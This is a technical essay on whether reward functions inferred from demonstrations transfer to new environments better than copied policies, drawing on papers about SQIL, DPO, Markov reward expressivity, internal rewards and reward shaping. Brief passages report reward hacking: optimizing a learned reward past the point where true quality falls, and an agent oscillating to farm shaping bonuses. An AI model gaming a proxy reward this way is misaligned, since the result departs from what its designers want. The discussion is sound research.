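In experiments on random environments with 16 states and four actions, a reward that could depend on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour once the transitions changed. In another test, an agent learned to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall, and the experimenters then moved the opening to the right. With rewards that depended on actions, the agent still followed the old path, which was now blocked.

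In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) deliberately use a copying reward. Their agent receives 1 for taking the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else. They show that the method is closely related to cloning with an added term that accounts for the dynamics. Because unfamiliar states earn no reward, an agent that drifts off course learns to return to familiar ones. One of their tests starts a simulated car at right angles to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. Across their tasks, which also include Atari games and simulated robots, the method did better than ordinary cloning.

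This reward differs from C because it depends on where the demonstrator went as well as on what the demonstrator did. An agent that re-optimized it in the swapped building would take door b, giving up 1 at the door to earn 1 per step in room X, and would lose nothing. But the agent would also take door b in the building with the rerouted mail room, where the demonstrator cared only about passing through the mail room on the way to X. There it would earn 0 of a possible 0.9, while a copy of the old policy would earn the full 0.9.

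## Whether a reward is shorter than a policy

In a large maze, the reward looks far shorter than the policy. Suppose a robot has to reach one goal cell in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal only has to specify that cell, which takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A policy written as a table lists one of four moves for each of the 10,000 cells, which takes 2 bits per cell, or 20,000 bits in total.

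*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) makes a similar case using the example of a talented Go player. If the reward inferred from the player's games can depend only on who wins, it will encode winning as the player's goal. A learner that practises with this reward can discover more about good play than the recorded games contain. The reward is short because the designer restricted it to the final result.

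### Counting the maze and the planner

The 13.3 bits don't tell the robot which way to turn. It also needs a map of the maze and a planning algorithm. Anyone who has all three can compute the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the three together. If K stands for the length of the shortest program that produces something (its Kolmogorov complexity), then

K(policy) ≤ K(reward) + K(dynamics) + K(planner) + c

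where c is a constant for the code that connects the parts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a closely related argument to show that a preference for simplicity cannot identify a person's reward.

The 20,000-bit table is often longer than necessary to describe a policy. In a grid without walls, the robot can move sideways to the goal's column and then up or down to the goal. This policy needs the goal's position and one fixed rule, so it is about as short as the reward.

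Walls make the policy longer. Suppose the maze has exactly one route between any two cells, as many puzzle mazes do. The optimal policy gives a move for each of the 9,999 cells other than the goal, and each move uses a different passage. Such a maze has 9,999 passages, so the policy specifies the whole maze and the goal. Most mazes of this kind take more than 16,000 bits to describe, and so do their policies. The reward takes only 13.3 bits because that count leaves out the maze.

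A description of the task can reasonably leave out the map of the maze if the robot will get one anyway. When someone rebuilds the maze, the old map is useless and the robot needs a new one whatever the demonstrator taught it, so the demonstrator only has to supply the goal. But this shorter description is enough only if the robot gets a map and a planner from another source.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that tries every possible plan is short but may take far too long to run. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) therefore measures complexity by the circuits and neural networks needed to compute each object. It builds decision problems around 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Small circuits of fixed depth can compute the reward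 and the dynamics together, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar gap between the complexity of the optimal Q-function and that of the reward and dynamics, and reports that the gap was common in experiments on standard environments. For an agent that has no time to plan, the policy can therefore be more complex than the reward and dynamics combined.

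### Tasks with a simpler policy

In other tasks the policy is at least as simple as the reward. Feng and Zhong build a second family of problems in which small circuits of fixed depth can compute the reward, the dynamics, and the optimal policy, and only the optimal values are hard to compute.

The policy can also be much shorter than the reward. Suppose a fruit picker walks along a row of 1,000 trees and decides at each one whether to pick the fruit. Either way, the picker moves on to the next tree. Each tree's fruit is worth between 1 and 256 coins, with no pattern to the values. The reward takes 8 bits per tree, or 8,000 bits in total, but the optimal policy is "always pick".

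Now suppose the picker gets a smaller basket, so that picking from one tree fills it and ends the walk. If the first tree is worth 1 coin and the second 256, an agent with the true reward waits for the second tree and earns 0.9 × 256, or about 230, after discounting. An agent that always picks earns 1. The reward function therefore transfers to the smaller basket and the policy doesn't, even though the policy has the shorter description.

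*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recommends choosing between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning by asking which gives the "most parsimonious description of the desired behavior", and adds that the answer depends on the problem. In the orchard, this test favours cloning, but cloning is the wrong choice if the basket might change.

A reward of 1 for every pick would also explain the picker's behaviour, and it is as short as the policy. Since any deterministic policy has a copying reward of this kind, the shortest reward that *explains* a policy is never much longer than the policy itself, but the true reward can be. (Some tasks have no reward that expresses them, so for those the comparison doesn't arise.)

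### Fewer candidates, fewer demonstrations

Short descriptions help a learner because there are few of them. A description of 13.3 bits can name only 10,000 goals, while a table of 20,000 bits can hold any of 4^10,000 policies. Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee for cloning that requires a number of demonstrations proportional to log(2N/δ), where N is the number of candidate policies and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, a learner that considers every table needs about 1,075 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee as one that considers only the 10,000 policies that lead to some goal.

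Both learners in this comparison are cloning. The second has a better list of candidate policies, which someone prepared by running a planner for every possible goal. The list is short because the rewards are short, but preparing it required the map of the maze.

Rewards have a further advantage when a task has many correct answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees questions, each with one correct answer chosen by a demonstrator. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each. A single reward can specify which answers are correct, but demonstrators may choose different ones. If each demonstrator chooses evenly among some favourites, there are 1,023 possible sets of favourites per question. Recording one demonstrator's sets for all 100 questions takes about 1,000 bits, which a learner doesn't need if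 it only has to answer correctly.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, for an optimal demonstrator, assuming a small set of candidate rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a small set of candidate policies. Their learner gives every candidate reward an initial weight of 1 and then repeats four steps:

1. Give the answer with the most total weight behind it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer.
3. Discard every candidate that counts the demonstrator's answer as wrong.
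4. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

The true reward's weight doubles with every mistake, but the total weight never rises, so a learner with N candidate rewards can make at most log₂ N mistakes. This is also the number of bits needed to name the goal. For 10,000 candidates, the limit is 13 mistakes.

Even with few candidate rewards, a learner can choose the wrong policy. Suppose one reward counts only the answer 0 as correct, and another counts both 0 and 1. If the first is the true reward, every demonstration is a 0, which fits both. A learner that picks any policy consistent with the data may settle on the second reward and answer 1 to every new question. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a clone, can fail in this way however many demonstrations it has. Their own learner answers 0, because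 that is correct under both rewards.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) summarizes a related result about demonstrators who solve the same task in different ways. The loss from imitating them shrinks at best in proportion to √(1/n), where n is the amount of data, while a learned checker's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. A hundred times more data would cut the imitation loss to a tenth at best and the checker's error to about a hundredth. However, the checker learns from demonstrations labelled with rewards, and inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have those labels.

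### Rewards and policies in language models

A language model is a policy that takes a prompt x and produces a response y. The dynamics are trivial because the model adds each new word to the end of the text. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

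Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective for the last step, which is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the policy π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

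r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it changes the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount. This affects neither the policy nor the predicted preferences.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, to which the reference model gives equal probability. With β = 1 and rewards of 2 and 0, the best policy chooses the first response 88% of the time. The logarithm in the formula then gives 0.57 and −1.43, which are the original rewards minus 1.43. Given π_ref and β, we can therefore compute the policy from the reward, and the reward from the policy up to a constant for each prompt, so the two contain the same information about which responses are better.

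Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this equivalence to skip the separate reward model. It adjusts the policy until the rewards implied by the formula agree with people's preferences.

### Learning to check and learning to generate

If the reward and the policy carry the same information, learning a reward first should bring no benefit. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an idealized case. If the reward models and policies cover the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum, learning a reward and then optimizing a policy against it produces the same policy as learning the policy directly.

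Their experiments gave a different result. They trained language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. The direct method applied DPO to human preferences between summaries. The two-stage method first trained a reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same network. It then generated 25 summaries per post and applied DPO to the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

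Swamy and colleagues propose that checking a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn from less data than a policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while direct training searches all policies. In their maze example, people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall over all other routes. A checker can learn from these preferences, but a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell.

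They trace this reasoning to Ng and Russell, who they say implicitly assumed that there are far fewer candidate rewards than policies. Reward and policy networks of the same size can represent equally many functions, so the modern version of the argument must also assume that training needs less data to find simple functions. The equivalence between rewards and policies doesn't rule this out, because getting a reward from a policy takes a logarithm, while finding the best policy for a reward takes reinforcement learning, which is much harder. A reward obtained word by word from a policy also behaves like a Q-function, which already includes the results of planning.

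Several experiments test the proposal. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy, which suggests that checking summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, so extra practice data does not seem to explain the advantage.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear if checking and generating were equally hard. They first tested this with two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the second stage raised the win rate by only about 1%. The switch to GPT-4o as the labeller probably doesn't explain the small gain, because the second stage had still helped when GPT-4o labelled full-length summaries.

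Another test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. A perfect checker would have to store the human summaries, and a generator with access to them could copy them. The second stage brought no improvement here. More direct training raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

These two tests are the best evidence for the proposal. An experiment that varied the amount of data is less informative. The proposal implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited data, but it stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward models might have become more complex as they received more data. That possibility makes it hard to count the result for or against the proposal.

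Razin, Lin and colleagues challenge part of this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They compare ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which use the DPO formula to compute rewards from a language model. Implicit reward models are often less accurate, and Swamy and colleagues had attributed this to the difficulty of learning a generator. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can be a perfect checker without becoming a good generator. To score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, it need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 2 and the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a perfect checker might still produce one only about seven times in a trillion.

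One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model told correct cycles from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but it could not generate a single correct cycle.

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models often do worse than ordinary ones because they rely more on the exact words of a response. The implicit models were less accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This weakens Swamy and colleagues' account of why the implicit models are less accurate. Razin and colleagues did not test whether searching only among policies that suit simple rewards leads to a better final policy, so that question remains open.

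*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) offers another possible reason for the two-stage method's advantage. If the policy model cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF can still find the best policy the model can represent, while DPO may learn a worse one. This could happen even if the reward were no simpler than the policy.

All these experiments keep the dynamics of text generation fixed. They support the claim that reward functions can be easier to learn from limited data, but don't test whether rewards transfer to new dynamics.

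### Short rewards that are wrong

A reward that is easy to learn may still be inaccurate. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that take few resources to run and stay reliable under heavy optimization exist only in formal domains such as mathematical proof, running code and the rules of games. In one of its simulations, a checker whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality picked the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved only 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect checker would have. The paper also cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing a learned reward kept raising its score while true quality peaked and then fell.

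Choosing the shortest reward that fits the behaviour does not solve the problem, because the all-zero reward fits any behaviour and is even shorter than the name of a goal.

Even a sensible short reward can leave out something important. Suppose the demonstrator in the maze wants to reach the goal and avoid 20 cells with wet floors. Naming all 21 cells takes about 280 bits. There is only one route to the goal, so as long as the goal is worth the trip, the demonstrator takes that route whether or not it crosses a wet floor. The 13-bit reward for reaching the goal fully explains this behaviour, and a learner biased toward short descriptions will choose it. If someone then removes a wall and opens a shortcut across the wet cells, the robot will take the shortcut, while the demonstrator would keep to a dry route.

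## Whether a task's reward stays the same when the environment changes

The demonstrator who avoids wet floors has the same reward before and after someone opens the shortcut, and only the robot's estimate of it was wrong. The argument for rewards assumes that every task likewise has a single reward function that identifies good behaviour whatever the dynamics. This assumption fails if no reward function expresses the task, or if the right one changes with the environment.

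### Tasks that no reward expresses

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum over time of a single numerical reward that the agent receives.

David Abel and colleagues examine the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, by writing a reward function. Alice might think of the task in three ways:

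- as a set of acceptable policies, each better than every other policy;
- as an ordering of policies from good to bad, which can leave some pairs unranked;
- as an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

The reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Abel and colleagues prove that under each of the three definitions, some tasks have no such reward.

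Their main example is a task in which the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Picture a guard who walks back and forth between a front gate and a back gate, and either opens or locks each gate on arrival. Alice wants the guard to open one gate and lock the other, and doesn't care which is which. Write f for the reward at the front gate and b for the reward at the back gate. A guard who starts at the front gets a return proportional to f + γb, so the two acceptable policies have returns proportional to

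f(open) + γb(lock) and f(lock) + γb(open)

and the two unacceptable ones have returns proportional to

f(open) + γb(open) and f(lock) + γb(lock)

Both pairs add up to the same total. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a reward can make a given set of policies, and no others, optimal only if the set can be described by listing the acceptable actions in each state separately. This is impossible for the guard, because the right action at one gate depends on the guard's choice at the other. No reward can capture the instruction "always go in the same direction" for the same reason.

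Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. Random sets of policies don't look much like tasks people care about, so this result is weak evidence about how often a real designer would run into the problem.

Recording more history in the state often solves this problem. For example, if the state also records what the guard did at the last gate, Alice can reward the guard for doing the opposite at the next one. But the learner must then keep the same record in any new environment.

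### One task in two environments

Abel and colleagues also prove a result relevant to transfer. Two buildings each have two rooms, and every room has buttons a and b. An agent starts in one of the rooms. In the first building, a keeps the agent in its current room and b moves it to the other room. In the second building, the buttons have the opposite effects. Alice's task for the agent is to press a in room 1 and b in room 2.

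In the first building, this policy takes the agent to room 1 and keeps it there, so a higher reward for room 1 expresses the task. In the second building, the same policy takes the agent to room 2, so the reward must be higher for room 2, and no reward that depends only on the state expresses the task in both buildings. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit.

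This conclusion depends on defining the task by its policies. If Alice wants an agent in room 1, the acceptable policy changes in the second building, but her reward for room 1 is still correct. If she wants those buttons pressed for their own sake, a reward for pressing them works in both buildings, but this copying reward only restates the policy. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't prove it.

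### Goals defined without an environment

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from outcomes instead of policies. They define a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The definition doesn't mention the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. They prove that a reward function and a discount factor express such a preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

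1. Completeness: the preference ranks any two lotteries, possibly as equal.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t).

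The last condition is new. It gives the value u of a history the familiar recursive form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

in which the discount can vary from step to step. The guard's task violates this condition, because the first gate determines which action is better at the second.

The theorem is the best support for the assumption that a task's reward stays fixed when the environment changes. The preference covers every possible history, including those the source environment can't produce, so the same reward r and discount γ express the goal in every environment with the same observations and actions. The discount has to transfer with the reward because it is part of the goal.

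But people have goals that violate the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward rules out values that we can't compare or trade against each other. Bowling and colleagues show that maximizing one quantity while keeping another within bounds can violate both independence and continuity.

A limit can also make the right reward depend on the environment. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the risk of an accident at or below 1% per trip, and its engineers try to express this as a penalty per accident:

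| Road | Fast trip | Slow trip | Right choice | Penalty that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | earns 12, risk 1.0% | earns 10, risk 0.2% | fast | below 250 |
| Wet | earns 12, risk 1.1% | earns 10, risk 1.0% | slow | above 2,000 |

The firm's goal is the same in both kinds of weather, but expressing it takes a different penalty in each. An observer who watched driving only on dry roads might infer a penalty of 100, which would make taxis drive too fast in the rain.

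A learner that is trying to do what the firm wants has to work with the goal the firm has, even if the firm is irrational not to put a fixed price on accidents. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) draws a similar lesson for inverse reinforcement learning. It uses a related theorem to argue that a reward function may capture an agent's preferences badly unless those preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions.

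### Rewards for limited agents

Even a reward that expresses the task in every environment may be a poor one for an agent to learn from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the agent's fitness, which measures how well it does by an outside standard. They call a reward optimal if it gives a particular agent the highest average fitness across a particular set of environments.

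In one experiment, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with interior walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these corners varied between environments. Eating satisfied the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after it drank, its thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values from experience. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

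The obvious reward function, which rewarded the agent only for satisfying its hunger, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 1.0 or 0.5 when it was not hungry, depending on whether it was thirsty. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04 while the agent was hungry, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included such a penalty. Those that made drinking too attractive kept the agent at the water and away from the food.

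In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps because it compensates for the agent's limits. In one test, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only on its own square and couldn't remember where it had looked. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while moving at random yielded one every 167. Sorg and colleagues then added a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same place, and tuned the weights of the two rewards by simulation. The bird now ate a worm about every 13 steps, compared with every 9 for an agent that could remember where it had looked.

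In another version the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths but made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with unlimited computation never needs a reward other than the designer's own.

These results qualify the claim that the true reward has a transfer loss of zero. That claim assumes a learner that optimizes its reward perfectly. A limited learner may score higher on the true reward if it optimizes a different one, and the best reward for it to optimize can depend on both the environment and the learner's limits.

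A tuned reward can transfer too. Sorg and colleagues built one room with a dark area where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and another where a fan usually blew it backwards from one square. They gave the bird a small reward for trying unfamiliar actions and a penalty for being in places where its predictions were unreliable. They tuned the weights separately for each room.

| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, windy room |
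|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Tuned for the windy room | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Approximate optimum | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both tuned rewards worked well in both rooms, probably because they penalized unreliable predictions and did not refer to particular squares. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. The rooms were also similar, since the best policy in each was to walk around the difficult squares.

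### Rewards fitted to one algorithm or layout

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To study the consequences, they trained the hungry and thirsty agent with 5,196 different rewards.

They ranked the rewards by how long the agent kept its hunger satisfied during training, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. One reward kept hunger satisfied for about 13,000 of 400,000 training steps with the higher discount factor and about 94,000 with the lower one. (A changed discount factor can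 also spoil a reward inferred from behaviour.)

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had an optimal policy that solved the task. With food and water in the most distant corners, only 47% did.

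For example, one participant's reward function gave the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. On a 4-by-4 grid, the walk from water to food takes 3 to 9 steps, depending on the layout. The agent has a 73% chance of reaching the food before its thirst returns on a 3-step walk, but only a 39% chance on a 9-step walk. On the longer walk, it risks losing a steady 0.5 per step for a small chance to eat, so the optimal policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

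The participants could have used a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, which is correct in every layout and which all the available algorithms could learn from, but 97% of them added something to it. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had already tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. These results concern one small task, but they show that a reward can work well in its source environment and fail after a modest change, even when an expert who knows the task writes it by hand.

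### New states and features

So far only the dynamics or the layout have changed. A new environment may also contain states that the source environment lacked, and whether the reward carries over then depends on how the reward function represents those states.

Suppose the demonstrator in the original two-room building goes to room X because it is the only heated room. In that building, "1 for being in X" and "1 for being in a heated room" are the same reward. A builder then adds a room Z behind door b and moves the heater into it. The first reward doesn't assign a value to Z. If a learner with that reward treats the value as 0, it goes to X and earns 0 of a possible 9 under the second reward, while a learner with the second reward goes to Z and earns all 9.

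Whether the demonstrator's reward stayed the same also depends on how we describe it. It has changed if we describe it as a list of rooms, because X is no longer worth anything, but not if we describe it as a rule about heating. Arora and Doshi suggest that a learner can probably extend a reward to extra states. They are therefore right when the reward uses features that the new states share and that explain why the old ones were good.

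Entirely new features are harder to handle. If Z also has loud music, and no room in the old building did, we can't tell how much the music matters from the demonstrator's behaviour or from a reward written for the old building. The demonstrator may not have an opinion about it yet, in which case there is no complete preference to write a reward for.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat even a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ is the written reward and w the true one, then

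P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β × return under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment )

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to the values of w that could have led to it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer considered grass, dirt and a target, but not lava. The designer's environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect any return there. The robot therefore learns nothing from the written reward about how lava should be weighted, even if the designer set that weight to zero.

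Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a robot avoid risk. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and 10 on a lava square, and a detour would lower its reward by 4. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives through the lava, as it would if it took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible weight, −10, so it takes the detour.

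In their simulations, robots that planned in this way entered lava less often than robots that optimized the written reward exactly as stated. The method also helped when two sensors had always given matching readings in the designer's environment but gave different readings for lava, which one identified as grass and the other as the target. The robot using the method went to a target for which both readings matched. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

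The robot's caution makes it avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar square held gold worth 10, the detour would reduce the robot's total reward by 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask their designers about such cases. The method also works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates the robot considers.

### A fixed objective behind a changing reward

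Defenders of the argument can accept these findings and reply that the ultimate objective stays fixed while the training reward varies. Singh and colleagues changed the agent's reward 3,240 times but always measured fitness the same way, and Sorg and colleagues always counted worms. On this view, the objective transfers, and the training reward is a tool that the designer rebuilds for each environment and learner.

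This reply works well for the hungry agent, whose objective is short, correct in every layout and easy enough to learn from. It doesn't help the taxi firm, whose goal stays the same across environments when stated as a rule about risk, but not when stated as a penalty on accidents. An objective has to be abstract enough to stay correct when the environment changes, but concrete enough for a learner to evaluate in the new one. "Do whatever the designer would want" stays correct in every environment, including those with new features, but a learner can't compute it.

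Rebuilding the training reward also takes work. Singh and colleagues simulated whole lifetimes for every candidate reward, and Sorg and colleagues used simulation to tune their reward weights. Both methods needed access to the environment, or a model of it, before the agent could act well there.

The reply is weakest when the reward is inferred from behaviour, because an observer sees an agent pursue its training reward and may never see the objective behind it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar distinction in biology between a terminal goal that operates across generations and instrumental goals, such as finding nutrients, that operate within a lifetime.

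In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food at once, and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes in itself, so the agent had practised opening them by the time the food arrived. An observer who watched only the first half would never see the agent eat, and might infer that it was rewarded only for opening boxes, when its actual reward for eating was far higher. A learner given the inferred reward in a new environment, where food lies on the ground, would have no reason to eat it.

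## Many different rewards explain the same behaviour

An observer who watched the box-opening agent for its whole life would at least see it eat. But even an observer who knows the exact dynamics and what the demonstrator would do in every state usually can't tell which reward the demonstrator is pursuing, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Transfer could still work if every reward that explains the old behaviour also leads to good behaviour in the new environment.

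### Rewards that make a policy optimal

The all-zero reward fits any behaviour because every policy earns the same under it. Ng and Russell call this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and work out exactly which state-only rewards make a given policy optimal.

Let R be a list with one reward per state, P_π the transition probabilities when the agent follows the demonstrator's policy, and P_u the transition probabilities when it takes action u everywhere. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state,

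(P_π − P_u)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action u

Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equations. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the vector of state values, V^π. The agent gets the current state's reward whatever it does, so its action affects only which state comes next. The condition therefore requires the next state's average value to be at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other.

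In the two-room building, where the demonstrator takes door a to room X, the condition reduces to R(X) ≥ R(Y), and the reward in S can be anything. The true reward, 1 in X and 0 in Y, satisfies this condition, but so do 1,000,000 in X and 0 in Y, −5 in X and −6 in Y, and 0 in both rooms. More demonstrations of the same policy can't rule out any of these rewards.

Ng and Russell propose choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, this method assigns 1 to X and −1 to Y, so door a appears better than door b by 18 instead of 9. An agent with either reward would still go to X if someone swapped the doors. But if the door to X had a toll of 10, a learner with the inferred reward would go through it and the demonstrator would not.

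*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the standard example of a constant reward makes the problem look worse than it is. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward would use both doors of the two-room building equally often, so a demonstrator who takes door a twenty times as often as door b can't have that reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a weaker assumption also excludes the zero reward here. If the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, then any action the demonstrator never takes must be worse. More than one reward is still possible under either assumption.

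### Potential shaping

A designer can speed up learning by adding small rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. It can go wrong. If an agent gets an extra reward for every step toward the exit of a corridor, it may step back and forth forever to collect the extra reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to additions that lack a particular form. The safe form is

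R′(s, u, s′) = R(s, u, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so the return of every path from the same starting state changes by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition to the reward that lacks this form might make the agent behave suboptimally.

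The theorem lets a designer choose Φ freely, but it also means that an observer has to consider every Φ that the demonstrator's reward might contain. The problem remains when the demonstrator's behaviour is soft-optimal, because shaping lowers the soft Q-values of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s), which leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

In the two-room building, one possible potential is the value function itself, with Φ(S) = 9, Φ(X) = 10 and Φ(Y) = 0. The shaped rewards are then

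- door a in S: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- door b in S: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9
- each step in X: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- each step in Y: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

The shaped reward penalizes door b by 9 and is zero everywhere else. An agent that optimizes it in the original building takes door a, and a soft-optimal agent makes exactly as many mistakes as the demonstrator. But this reward no longer shows that there is anything good about room X.

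What happens after the doors are swapped depends on whether the penalty belongs to the action or to the transition:

| | Penalty for action b in S | Penalty for moving from S to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Choice with the original doors | a | a |
| Choice with the swapped doors | a | b |
| True return after the swap | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

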